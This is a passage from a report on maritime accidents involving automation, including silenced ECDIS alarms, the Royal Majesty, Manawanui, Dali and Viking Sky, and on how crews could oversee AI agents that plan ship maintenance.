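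The study is qualitative, and the 31 ships were not a random sample, so it cannot show what share of the world's officers sail with silent alarms. It does show that the habit is common on ships that have not had an accident. It also lists 15 groundings between 2008 and 2017 in which the way the crew set up or used ECDIS contributed. In eight of them, the audible alarm did not sound because it was disabled, muted or faulty, or for some other reason.

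Evidence published since then is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *From Paper to Digital*, a questionnaire study of 154 working seafarers, found that most consider ECDIS good for safety, but it also found inconsistent use of the safety contour, insufficient training and repeated system crashes. These findings are based on the seafarers' own reports, and nobody inspected their equipment.

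A working alarm does not always prevent a grounding either. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) describes a ship that ran onto an island in the Little Minch at 03:32 on 25 July 2021, sixteen months after Kaami struck rocks in the same passage. The look-ahead alarm can be heard on the ship's voyage recording. In November 2023 MAIB also warned about the bridge watch alarm, which sounds unless someone presses a button every few minutes to show that they are awake. Since this alarm became mandatory, MAIB had completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that in 20 of them an officer was alone on watch in darkness or poor visibility, the watch alarm was disabled, or both. On Muros the watch alarm was on, but the lookout kept resetting it, so it could not show whether the officer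 was awake.

### Careless crews or poor design?

The Ovit grounding is the strongest case for blaming the crew. The company's manual included instructions to keep the alarms on, an explanation of how to calculate the safety settings and an ECDIS checklist, which nobody filled in. The officers had long tolerated the silent alarm without reporting it. When the chief officer phoned to report what he thought was an engine alarm, the master stayed in his cabin, although his ship was apparently drifting without power in one of the world's busiest straits. The chief inspector, Steve Clinch, wrote in the accident report's foreword that some people will operate systems badly as long as the systems allow it.

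Carelessness explains the wider pattern less well. Muros's second officer had trained on the ship's model of electronic chart system and used its menus "to good effect", according to MAIB. The passenger ferry Commodore Clipper hit a charted rock off Guernsey in 2014 with its alarm silenced under company policy. Masters across the fleet had complained that constant alarms distracted them from their work, and managers let the ships disable the sound without telling the flag state.

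The equipment also made a difference. MAIB tried Muros's settings on four other approved ECDIS models. On some, the user could not switch off the look-ahead. Others did not accept a safety depth shallower than the contour, the combination that could have kept Muros's alarm from working. Manufacturers also used different names for the look-ahead. One ferry officer in the 2018 interviews had searched the manual for "guard zone" and found nothing, because the manual called it "lookahead".

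MAIB's position shifted as the cases accumulated. In 2017 it acknowledged that its earlier reports had focused on whether operators could use ECDIS. It now suspected that the first models had been built mainly to meet IMO's standards, with too little attention to users. The 2021 study goes further and suggests that designers automated many warnings because the technology allowed it, without testing the results with different crews, in different waters and with chart data of varying quality.

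The design explanation has problems too. Alarms are a nuisance mainly in port approaches, but the four ships grounded on coastal passages, where alarms are rarer and a lone officer at night needs them most. The investigators found it difficult to understand why officers leave alarms off there. Part of the reason may be that an officer who silences the ECDIS on the way out of port would have to find the right menu again at sea to turn the alarms back on, and a silent ECDIS gives no reminder.

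Poor design also cannot explain why nobody checked the plans. A second person could have spotted the Varne Bank on the right chart in seconds, and masters were supposed to approve voyage plans long before ECDIS existed. The masters of Ovit and Muros skipped the check. On Kaami, the procedure for it stopped working when the master and chief officer swapped jobs. Trust in the screen does not explain every accident either. When the tanker Key Bora hit an obstruction near a pier on Skye in March 2020, the ECDIS showed the danger, but the crew had preferred a local survey that did not, according to The Press and Journal's *Maps didn't show boulder which grounded chemical tanker near Skye*.

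On this evidence, design better explains why the warnings were off or ignored, and weak supervision better explains why bad routes got as far as they did. Neither explanation shows whether ECDIS has made ships safer or less safe overall, because investigators count groundings but have no count of the ships that turned away in time because an officer saw their position on the screen.

### What approval, training and audits missed

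The ECDIS models on Ovit, Muros and Kaami all had certificates of compliance with international rules. Such a certificate shows that a model can produce the required alarms, but not that the unit on a particular bridge makes a sound or that its settings suit the ship. Ovit even had an installation certificate confirming that the system had been tested at sea. In 2014 MAIB recommended that Britain's maritime agency propose to IMO that ECDIS undergo annual performance checks, as voyage recorders already do.

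Approval is also a poor guide to how many alarms the crew will get. More than 3,000 warnings for one voyage met the standard, though no officer on watch could read them all. To find out whether people will heed a tool's warnings, a company has to count how many it gives on an ordinary voyage and how many of those are worth acting on.

The training on three of the four ships met the formal requirements. Ovit's officers had taken both the general course and a course on their own model, and still could not use it safely. The master had been embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers, and learned little. On Kaami both officers had completed the required courses, but the investigation found those courses inadequate. An AMSA *Maritime safety awareness bulletin* that uses Kaami as a case study also describes ships that Australia detained because their officers were unfamiliar with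 ECDIS, so port inspectors can find this problem when they look for it. Asking an officer to set the safety contour for the next voyage would be a better test than checking a certificate, which shows only that the officer attended a course.

Auditors and inspectors had been aboard three of the ships before they grounded, and their findings on navigation were mostly good:

| Ship | Check | Findings on navigation |
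|---|---|---|
| Ovit | Company audit, August 2012 | Passage planning "okay"; officers familiar with ECDIS |
| Ovit | Flag state inspection, November 2012 | Officers had no certificates for this ECDIS model |
| Ovit | Classification society survey, July 2013 | No problems with the equipment |
| Ovit | Oil industry inspection, ten days before grounding | Passage plan well prepared; one book out of date and one compass repeater not working |
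| Muros | Audit by the DPA, January 2016 | No non-conformities |
| Muros | Audit by the Spanish authorities, March 2016 | No non-conformities |
| Kaami | Audit by the DPA, a month before grounding | No discrepancies in voyage planning or ECDIS use |

Some of these results may have been fair at the time. Most of Ovit's checks took place before the officers involved had joined, and someone could have disabled Muros's alarm after the audits. Audits also only sample a ship's work. Kaami's result is harder to excuse. ECDIS use was on the list, but the DPA did not check the safety contour or whether the look-ahead was on. He had been a master, but he had never sailed with ECDIS as the main means of navigation or taken a course in it. Six years earlier, MAIB had warned that many auditors lacked even a basic understanding of ECDIS. It asked two industry bodies to write a set of questions for them.

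Checking an ECDIS is harder than checking a paper chart for corrections or a certificate for its date, because the auditor needs to know which settings matter and someone must have written down what they should be. The company should also treat silencing an alarm as a change to the SMS, with a reason, an approver and a review date. On Commodore Clipper the fleet's managers knew the alarm had been silenced, but on Muros nobody could tell the investigators who had done it.

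ECDIS also keeps changing after approval. In 2017 a new version of the rules for displaying charts, partly intended to reduce alarms, slowed some older units so badly that companies had to replace them. Officers had no quick way to report such problems to the people who write the standards. DMAIB and MAIB concluded that IMO has very few ways to collect users' experience and act on it, and that its committees meet too rarely to do this. They described ECDIS as still in its implementation phase after about 25 years of development.

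## Why do people miss the failures of automated systems?

Some accidents involving automation on ships happened because an alarm stayed silent. In others, officers looked at the equipment regularly but did not notice that it had lost its signal or was in a different mode from the one they thought it was in. A company that asks people to check an AI agent's work relies on the same kind of attention.

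### Royal Majesty loses its GPS signal

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, which came loose at its connector about 52 minutes after departure. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked. Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's speed and heading. This method does not account for wind or current, and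 an east-northeasterly wind was steadily pushing the ship off its route.

The receiver warned the crew with a one-second chirp, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small characters on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot could not read that mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blanks or stop sending. The receiver's designers expected other equipment to check the mark. The industry's data standard allowed both approaches, but the NTSB found that the autopilot's maker should have programmed it to read the mark.

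The autopilot had its own loud alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 meters. But the autopilot made its estimate by dead reckoning from the compass and speed log. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning with the same inputs, the two positions agreed, and the alarm stayed silent for the rest of the voyage.

The crew's manual check failed for a similar reason. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart always matched the autopilot's display. The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land and showed the ship's correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded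 that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them, because the growing gap would have been hard to miss. A printer at the back of the bridge also logged the GPS data. For the rest of the voyage, it recorded a constant speed of 12.7 knots and a course that the ship was not steering.

The crew also missed clues outside the window. At about 18:45, the chief officer was expecting the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes when a target appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he did not tell the master that he had identified it by radar alone.

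The second officer took over at 20:00. His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see. He acknowledged each report and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The depth alarm could have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, the setting for port, instead of the usual 3 meters.

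The NTSB partly blamed the second officer in its statement of probable cause, but it also cited the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. The company had not bought the manufacturer's training. New officers learned from colleagues in routine conditions, which gave them little practice with malfunctions, and they were not tested afterward. Company rules required them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how. The master visited the bridge often, but he looked at the same chart and display as everyone else.

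Experience had also taught the officers to rely on the loud alarm, which was meant as a backup, and to stop reading the letters "SOL" and "DR". Whenever the GPS signal was briefly poor, the letters appeared, the radar map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. The NTSB calls this primary/backup inversion, a term from a 1980 aviation paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry.

### Manawanui's crew forget the autopilot

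HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, was surveying the seabed off Samoa on 5 October 2024, about half a nautical mile from a reef. It steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers mounted in pods that can turn to push the ship in any direction. The times below come from the ship's voyage recorder, as set out in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340°, toward the reef, under manual steering |
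| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot |
| 18:13:36 | The officer of the watch and his supervisor discuss machinery breakdown drills |
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn right, but the thrusters hold 340° |
| 18:15:20 | An ECDIS alarm starts, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern, at 80% power |
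| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, with the thrusters still pushing the ship ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control |

The ship had been in autopilot for only 99 seconds when the officer tried to turn. In autopilot, his orders changed the thrusters' power but not their direction, so his attempt to stop the ship sped it up from about 6 knots to more than 10. This must have looked to him like a mechanical failure, and the conversation about breakdowns a minute earlier may have made that explanation come to mind more readily. The court found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering failure.

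Although the crew wrongly diagnosed a thruster failure, they should still have taken the ship out of autopilot, because that is the first step in the drill for a thruster failure. They had planned to practice machinery failures that morning but did not, because the ship was so close to the reef. Nobody on the bridge took the ship out of autopilot until almost ten minutes after the grounding, when someone asked whether to take it "out of auto now". The ship caught fire and sank the next day, but everyone on board survived.

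A supervisor was on the bridge because surveying near a reef is risky. He had not completed all the training courses on the thrusters, and neither he nor the commanding officer held the navy's sign-off for officers who know a particular ship. The officer of the watch did, but the court decided that he had not been eligible for it because he had not taken the required courses. When the ship failed to turn, the supervisor suggested using the bow thruster and the wind and sea. He shared the bridge team's mistaken understanding of what was happening.

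The navy's seaworthiness board had never approved HMNZS *Manawanui* for survey work. A task to deal with the ship's incomplete risk register had been due by June 2023 and was still open. The court of inquiry chose not to look for a single root cause, because it thought this would hide how several weaknesses had combined. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the chief of navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, describes a gap between "work as imagined and work as done". On paper, a qualified officer was navigating under a qualified supervisor.

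### A watch alarm nobody knew was off

Just after midnight on 3 April 2024, the container ship Sitc Danang collided with a Chinese fishing vessel off Hainan Island, hours after leaving port for Vietnam. The fishing vessel capsized and eight people went missing, according to India Seatrade News' *Eight missing after SITC boxship collides with Chinese fishing trawler*.

Investigators found that a container ship's bridge watch alarm was either not activated or improperly configured. An IMO sub-committee considered the case in July 2026. ABS reports that the investigation pointed to a gap in IMO's performance standard for these alarms, which requires the equipment to record its alarms but not whether it is switched on. The record can therefore look the same whether the officer was alert all night or the alarm was off.

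Some delegations objected that newer voyage recorders already log the alarm's status every 30 seconds. They argued that the main cause was people failing to follow procedures, not a technical weakness. The sub-committee asked a working group to analyze the accident further and consider whether the standard needs review.

Sailing with the alarm off is common enough that MAIB issued a warning about it in 2023. A status log does not keep anyone awake, but a Company can only correct the habit if it knows about it. With a log, an internal auditor could find out in an afternoon how many nights a ship had sailed without the alarm. A master who comes up to the bridge at midnight would get little help from the log and would need a visible sign that the alarm is off.

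### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to miss problems it does not report. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, as Royal Majesty's second officer did when he trusted the map over his lookouts. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The ship's officers made this error when they assumed the GPS was working because the position alarm was silent.

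The classic account of the underlying problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events because their attention drifts fairly quickly when nothing happens. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and both fade when the machine does the routine work. Better automation therefore gives operators less practice and leaves them with harder cases.

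In their 2010 review of experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, that experts are affected as well as beginners, and that instructions to be careful do not reliably prevent the problem. Their main explanation was that people look less often at a system that is usually right and spend the time on something else. This is often a sensible use of time, but it goes wrong on the rare occasions when the system fails.

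It is hard to call the officers of the Royal Majesty simply careless, because their navigation system had been reliable for about three and a half years and an officer who doubted every reading would get little else done. But checking the position against Loran-C once an hour, instead of plotting it from GPS, would have taken about the same effort and exposed the error many hours before the grounding.

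The autopilot's own manual warned that an officer who oversees a system that never goes wrong may lose interest, and it suggested automating the supervision as well. The position alarm was one such automated supervisor, but it could not detect the failure that mattered because both positions it compared came from the same instruments.

Loss of skill is a weaker explanation for this accident. All four officers had learned their trade on ships without an integrated bridge system, and the second officer had joined Royal Majesty less than six weeks before. They knew how to identify a buoy or check a strange light on the chart but stopped doing it. This suggests that a ship's routines can change people's habits well before their skills fade.

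Better evidence of fading skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, in experienced doctors.

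### Experiments on people who check AI

AI models often produce fluent text with a reason attached, a difficulty that Royal Majesty's officers did not face. Several recent experiments have tested how well people catch errors in such output.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors were free to disregard the advice, and all had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after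 adjustment. The sample was small and the researchers chose the errors, so the effect may be a different size in ordinary work. But the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training alone does not solve the problem.

People also miss more errors when disagreeing with the system takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labeling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. A comparable maintenance system would let a superintendent approve a postponement with one tap but require a written paragraph to reject it. Some approvals would then reflect the design of the form rather than the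 superintendent's judgment.

Another experiment looked at whether people who work with AI learn enough to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later test without AI, that group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's work. A junior engineer who has only ever approved an agent's risk assessments might also struggle to find faults in them.

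Some of the best evidence on what helps comes from a 2021 experiment with 199 participants. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before they could rely on the AI, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation along with the AI's answer, but participants liked them least. A Company that adopts this approach should expect complaints, and perhaps crews who enter any answer to get past the first screen.

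None of these participants were seafarers, and most of the experiments lasted hours, not months. AI models have also improved since 2025, so they make fewer errors, but people may not catch a larger share of them, because people pay less attention to a system that is rarely wrong. A shipping company could test this fairly by planting a few known errors among an agent's real proposals and counting how many the reviewers find, as airport security managers do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

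### AI lookout aids on ships

Shipping companies have also tried AI as a lookout aid. The Lloyd's Register test of one such system, Orca AI, did not show whether the officers noticed the vessels that the cameras missed.

Seaspan, a large owner of container ships, went from small trials of Orca AI to installing it on 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen led that work and now runs ship management for the shipping line CMA CGM's own fleet. In The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (2026), he says his team used the recordings mainly after the event, to study how captains maneuvered in and out of port, give them feedback and recognize those who did exceptionally well. The data also helped in discussions with local pilots, who were responsible for some of the risky patterns. Pedersen, an enthusiastic customer, reports immediate safety improvements but gives no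 figures.

Automation bias is less of a risk when the system is used this way, because nobody on the bridge has to rely on it at the time. The feedback may even build skill. Pedersen himself argues that the technology brings no benefit on a ship whose crew lacks ability and motivation. Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, says that there will always be a human in the loop and compares the change to what happened with airplanes. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because the NTSB's report on the Royal Majesty cites several air accidents in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments while the automation was flying.

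To settle the question, a trial would compare officers with and without the aid in the same waters and record which vessels the officers saw for themselves. The most important cases would be the vessels the system missed.

### What changes when the system is an AI agent

Several lessons from the older accidents apply directly to agents that handle a ship's records. The first concerns lost data. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to postpone the fuel pump overhaul and looks up the last test of the standby pump, but the ship's link is down. The database software might return an error message or an empty list. If the list is empty, the agent's model cannot tell whether nobody has tested the pump or the record was unreachable. This is similar to the mismatch between Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot, and it becomes more likely as companies connect tools from different suppliers. The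 remedy is also the same. Before the system goes into use, someone has to disconnect the data source on purpose and see what the person at the other end is shown.

To catch an agent's errors, a check has to use a separate source of information. A superintendent who compares an agent's recommendation with the agent's own summary of the records may miss an error that affects both, like a navigator who checks GPS by plotting its positions on a paper chart. A second AI model that reads the same database is not much better, since it will miss whatever the database lacks. An engineer who feels that a pump is hot has a separate source, as a navigator does when comparing GPS with Loran-C.

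The lesson about modes from the Manawanui also applies to an agent's level of authority. The same agent might be limited to drafting on one ship but able to change records directly on another, and an engineer who moves between them could easily confuse the two. An engineer might also correct a due date by hand, not realizing that the agent is still running and will move it again overnight. The screen should always show the current level of authority, and crews should know and practice one simple action that stops the agent. The Sitc Danang case is a reason for a Company to also log whenever anyone switches off an approval step, and who did it.

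An AI agent's behaviour can be harder to reproduce after an accident than that of older ship systems. An ECDIS follows fixed rules, so the same settings and chart produce the same warnings. Because such systems behave consistently, MAIB could run Muros's settings on other ECDIS models, and investigators could confirm in a laboratory what Royal Majesty's GPS receiver did without its antenna. An AI agent can give different answers to the same question on different days, and its supplier may have replaced the model since the accident. Repeating the task therefore shows what the agent might do, but not necessarily what it did.

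An agent can also give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Royal Majesty's GPS receiver showed a false position, but it also correctly showed "DR", for dead reckoning. An agent that proposes a week's delay might write that the standby pump passed its test last month when the record describes a different pump. This explanation does more harm than a recommendation with no reason given, because a careful reviewer would otherwise have asked about the standby pump. A link to the original record, as in DNV's RuleAgent, helps reviewers more than a longer explanation.

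A wrong database entry has few physical signs. The second officer of the Royal Majesty could have seen from lights, buoys and breaking water that the display was wrong, though he ignored them. But when a job's due date is wrongly changed, the new date looks like any other. And because an agent can make changes itself, one mistaken rule could move the same job on every ship in a fleet before anybody checks the first change.

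Agents are the easier case in two respects. Manawanui's crew had just over three minutes between the failed turn and the reef, whereas crews have days or weeks to correct most mistakes in maintenance or crewing records. Software can also do the dull comparisons that people neglect. After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended that bridge systems automatically compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. An agent could similarly check a ship's paperwork, for example by flagging running hours in the log that don't match those in the planned maintenance system. If the agent can only flag discrepancies and not change records, one that it misses leaves the crew no worse off, provided they keep making their own checks.

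The investigations into Royal Majesty and Manawanui concern conventional autopilots, and a bridge watch alarm is a timer, so they are evidence about how people behave around automation but not about how AI fails. To identify an AI agent as a factor in an accident, an investigator would need to know which model was running, which records it retrieved, what it showed the person who approved its proposal and how long that person looked at it. If the planned maintenance system stored only the new maintenance date and the approver's name, the accident would look like ordinary human error.

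## Can an AI agent plan a ship's maintenance safely?

An AI agent planning maintenance has to decide which machines need work now and which can wait. It has only sensor readings and written records to go on, and both can be wrong. The container ship Dali and the cruise ship Viking Sky are good test cases because both stayed afloat, so investigators could compare the records, sensors and alarms with the actual state of the machinery.

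### When a job falls due

A planned maintenance system (PMS) can schedule a job by calendar, running hours or condition. Calendar jobs recur at fixed intervals and suit equipment that ages even when idle, such as a switchboard. But crews end up opening a lot of equipment that has nothing wrong with it, and can damage it in the process.

Scheduling maintenance by running hours suits pumps and engines, which wear as they run. This method needs an accurate hour counter, and it never schedules maintenance for a machine that doesn't run.

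Under condition-based maintenance, the crew measures something that changes as a machine deteriorates, such as its temperature, its vibration or the metal particles in its oil, and does the work when the readings show it is needed. Predictive maintenance also estimates when the machine will fail. Neither works for a fault that gives no measurable sign beforehand.

Most ships combine the three approaches. On the ship with two fuel pumps, the crew might overhaul each pump after a set number of running hours, test the standby pump's automatic start on a calendar schedule, and monitor the temperature in between.

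The PMS also matters to the classification society. A surveyor normally has to examine each important machine once in a five-year cycle. If the society has approved the ship's PMS, the chief engineer can carry out many of these examinations during ordinary overhauls, and the surveyor checks the records at a yearly audit. Under an approved condition-monitoring scheme, good readings can sometimes replace opening the machine. An agent that edits such a PMS changes evidence that outsiders rely on, which is one reason the societies have begun to review AI software itself.

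Companies usually treat critical equipment separately. Postponing a job on it may require a risk assessment and the office's approval, and the ship may have to carry certain spares. Safety depends on both the condition of each machine and how the machines work together, since a worn pump is much more dangerous if its standby doesn't start.

### One job, from sensor to signature

Suppose the running fuel pump needs an overhaul every 8,000 hours and has reached 7,900. An agent with access to the PMS and the sensors would start by reading the pump's temperature, pressure and job history.

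The agent then has to predict whether the pump will last until the next port. Eric VanDerHorn of ABS, interviewed in Zeldovich's *AI Sets Sail*, explains that today's systems mostly detect anomalies. He expects future systems to find the cause and estimate how long the machine has left. Current software may therefore detect that the pump is hotter than usual, but whether maintenance can be postponed depends on how long the pump will keep running. There are few failures to learn from, partly because overhauls prevent them, and VanDerHorn notes that many owners don't want to share their data.

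The agent then proposes the new date, ideally with the date of the standby pump's last test, and orders seals for the next port. The new date depends on that delivery. If the ship diverts to another port, a person or system has to recognize that the change affects the seal delivery, or the overhaul will be postponed again for lack of seals.

Closing the job is the last step and gets the least attention, but it may have the longest effect because it restarts the counter. Suppose the engineer replaces the seals and writes that the bearings are worn and should be renewed at the next opportunity. If the agent takes this note to mean the overhaul is finished and closes the job, the next overhaul falls due after another 8,000 hours, or about eleven months of continuous running, and the worn bearings are mentioned only in a comment on the closed job. It would be safer for the agent to draft the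 entry and for the engineer who did the work to close the job.

### Dali: a loose wire and the wrong pump

At 01:25 on 26 March 2024, the Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore. About four minutes later it hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six highway workers died.

The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first blackout to a single loose signal wire in the main switchboard. A label sleeve covered too much of the wire's end and kept it from going all the way into its spring clamp, though the tip could still touch the clamp and carry current. When the tip lost contact, a breaker opened and cut power to the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pumps, and the main engine then shut down automatically. The control system gave no warning because, electrically, the event was the same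 as somebody opening the breaker on purpose.

The crew had completed a six-monthly switchboard inspection three days earlier and reported no abnormalities. The job card called for looking for loose small parts and checking the terminals, but neither it nor the manufacturer's instructions gave a method for checking signal wires. Testing thousands of connections by hand would mean switching off systems and pulling on delicate wires, which can cause faults. The NTSB recommends infrared cameras instead, because a poor contact runs hotter than a good one, and concluded that the cameras might have revealed this wire.

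An infrared survey on the day of the inspection might have found nothing, though. A connection heats up only while current flows through it, and the transformer behind that breaker had been out of use for at least seven months, until the crew switched to it the day before the accident.

An agent reading the planned maintenance system (PMS) would almost certainly have missed the loose wire in Dali's switchboard. No sensor measured it, no alarm had sounded, and the latest inspection had found no problem. If asked which jobs could wait, the agent could reasonably have suggested postponing work on the switchboard. At most, it might have noticed that one transformer had been idle for months. Crews commonly switch between transformers about twice a year, and Dali's manager, Synergy, made this a rule after the accident. An earlier switch might have exposed the fault in a less dangerous place.

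The ship's second problem was easier to find. The electrician restored power after 58 seconds, but 66 seconds later the ship blacked out again because its two running generators were short of fuel. A flushing pump, which the builder had intended for cleaning out pipes, was supplying their fuel. It had no standby and did not restart automatically after a power cut, so someone had to go down two decks with a flashlight to restart it. The generators' proper fuel pumps had standbys and restarted automatically, but crews had not used them for at least seven months. They believed that the pipes held the wrong fuel and perhaps bacterial growth, and that cleaning them would take days.

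The same flushing pump had caused a blackout in port the day before. The NTSB found that the second blackout at sea would probably not have happened if the proper pumps had been in use. It does not treat the flushing pump as a cause of the first blackout at sea, and the main engine had already stopped by the time of the second.

Synergy's office had several opportunities to notice the arrangement. In January 2024 the then chief engineer mentioned it in an email copied to the ship's technical manager. The generators' fuel pumps were on the checklist for the company's twice-yearly inspections, but none of the last four reports mentioned that the pumps were out of use. One report included a photograph of the flushing pump's gauges showing pressure. After the accident, a technical manager told investigators that the arrangement was unacceptable because there was only one pump.

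If the planned maintenance system recorded running hours for the pumps, an agent could have noticed that two generators were gaining hours while their own fuel pumps gained none. But an agent scheduling overhauls by running hours might have taken the same figures as a reason not to overhaul the pumps, since idle pumps don't wear. It would also have needed the ship's drawings to learn that the flushing pump could not restart automatically. Much would have depended on whether its task was to find contradictions in the records or work that could be postponed.

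### Viking Sky: too little oil in the tanks

On 23 March 2019, Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Hustadvika, a dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. It drifted to within a ship's length of running aground. All three working generators shut down because the pipes that drew lubricating oil from their tanks sucked in air as the ship rolled and pitched, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024).

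The ship was rolling by about 10 degrees when the first engine stopped, although SOLAS requires such machinery to keep working at 22.5 degrees. The tanks were too shallow to meet that requirement, and neither the shipyard nor the classification society had noticed this. But the investigators' simulation suggests that the accident would probably not have happened if the oil had been at the highest level the engine maker recommended. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* rejects some of the report's conclusions and recommendations, but it too attributes the blackout to low oil.

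The crew measured the oil by hand that morning and found how far it had fallen. The only minimum oil quantity given on board was in a shipyard drawing, and it worked out to one liter per kilowatt of engine power.

| Generator | Oil at delivery (m³) | Shipyard's minimum (m³) | Oil on the day (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Some of the drop for generators 2 and 4 is only apparent, because they were probably stopped when the yard recorded the delivery levels. A running engine holds some of the oil that would otherwise be in its tank. Even so, all three tanks were far below the minimum, which was meant to protect the quality of the oil and was too low to guarantee a supply in rough seas.

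Nobody had given the crew a correct oil level for the tanks. They changed part of the oil when tests showed that its chemistry was deteriorating, and added a little extra to cover what the engines burned. They thought the engines burned very little, but the maker's figures were 467 liters a week for the smaller engines and 635 for the larger ones. There was also reason to keep the tanks low, because a fuller tank meant losing more oil if water got in and the crew had to throw it all away.

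The level sensors made things worse. They were designed for liquid up to 15 meters deep but were measuring about half a meter. An error in the computer model of one tank made that tank's readings 568 liters too low. Crew members and service engineers adjusted a setting until the sensor readings matched the hand measurements, which hid the errors without fixing them. The crew stopped trusting the alarms and lowered the levels that triggered them. For generator 1, the alarm level went from 4.5 m³ in February 2017 to 3.0 m³ that July, and to below 2.3 m³ by the day of the accident. There was no log of who had changed it or why.

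Low-oil alarms still sounded on the voyage, but nobody added oil. The crew's heavy-weather checklist, which included "optimizing" the oil levels, was marked complete.

An agent that relied on the sensors could have made the same mistake as the crew. Low-oil alarms had sounded many times without any harm, so a model trained on the historical data would probably learn to ignore them. An agent that could read all the documents and records would have had a better chance of catching the problem. It could have compared the hand measurements with the minimum on the last page of a six-page drawing, which the engineers generally did not know about. It could also have noticed that the checklist was complete but nobody had recorded any oil transfer. A language model is well suited to searching documents and matching records like this, provided somebody has given it access to the drawing and asked it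 to look.

A fourth generator was out of action when the ship sailed because its turbocharger had failed a week before the accident. The five sister ships had reported 33 turbocharger problems since September 2016, and there had been five failures on three of them in the previous two months. An agent with data from the whole fleet should find such a pattern easily. Without that generator, the ship no longer met the Safe Return to Port rules, which require a large passenger ship to have enough power to return to port after losing one engine room to fire or flooding. NSIA concluded that the ship should not have left Tromsø. But the company's safety management system had no procedure for a generator being out of action, so an agent that checked only the company's procedures would have found nothing wrong.

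### Missed faults and false alarms

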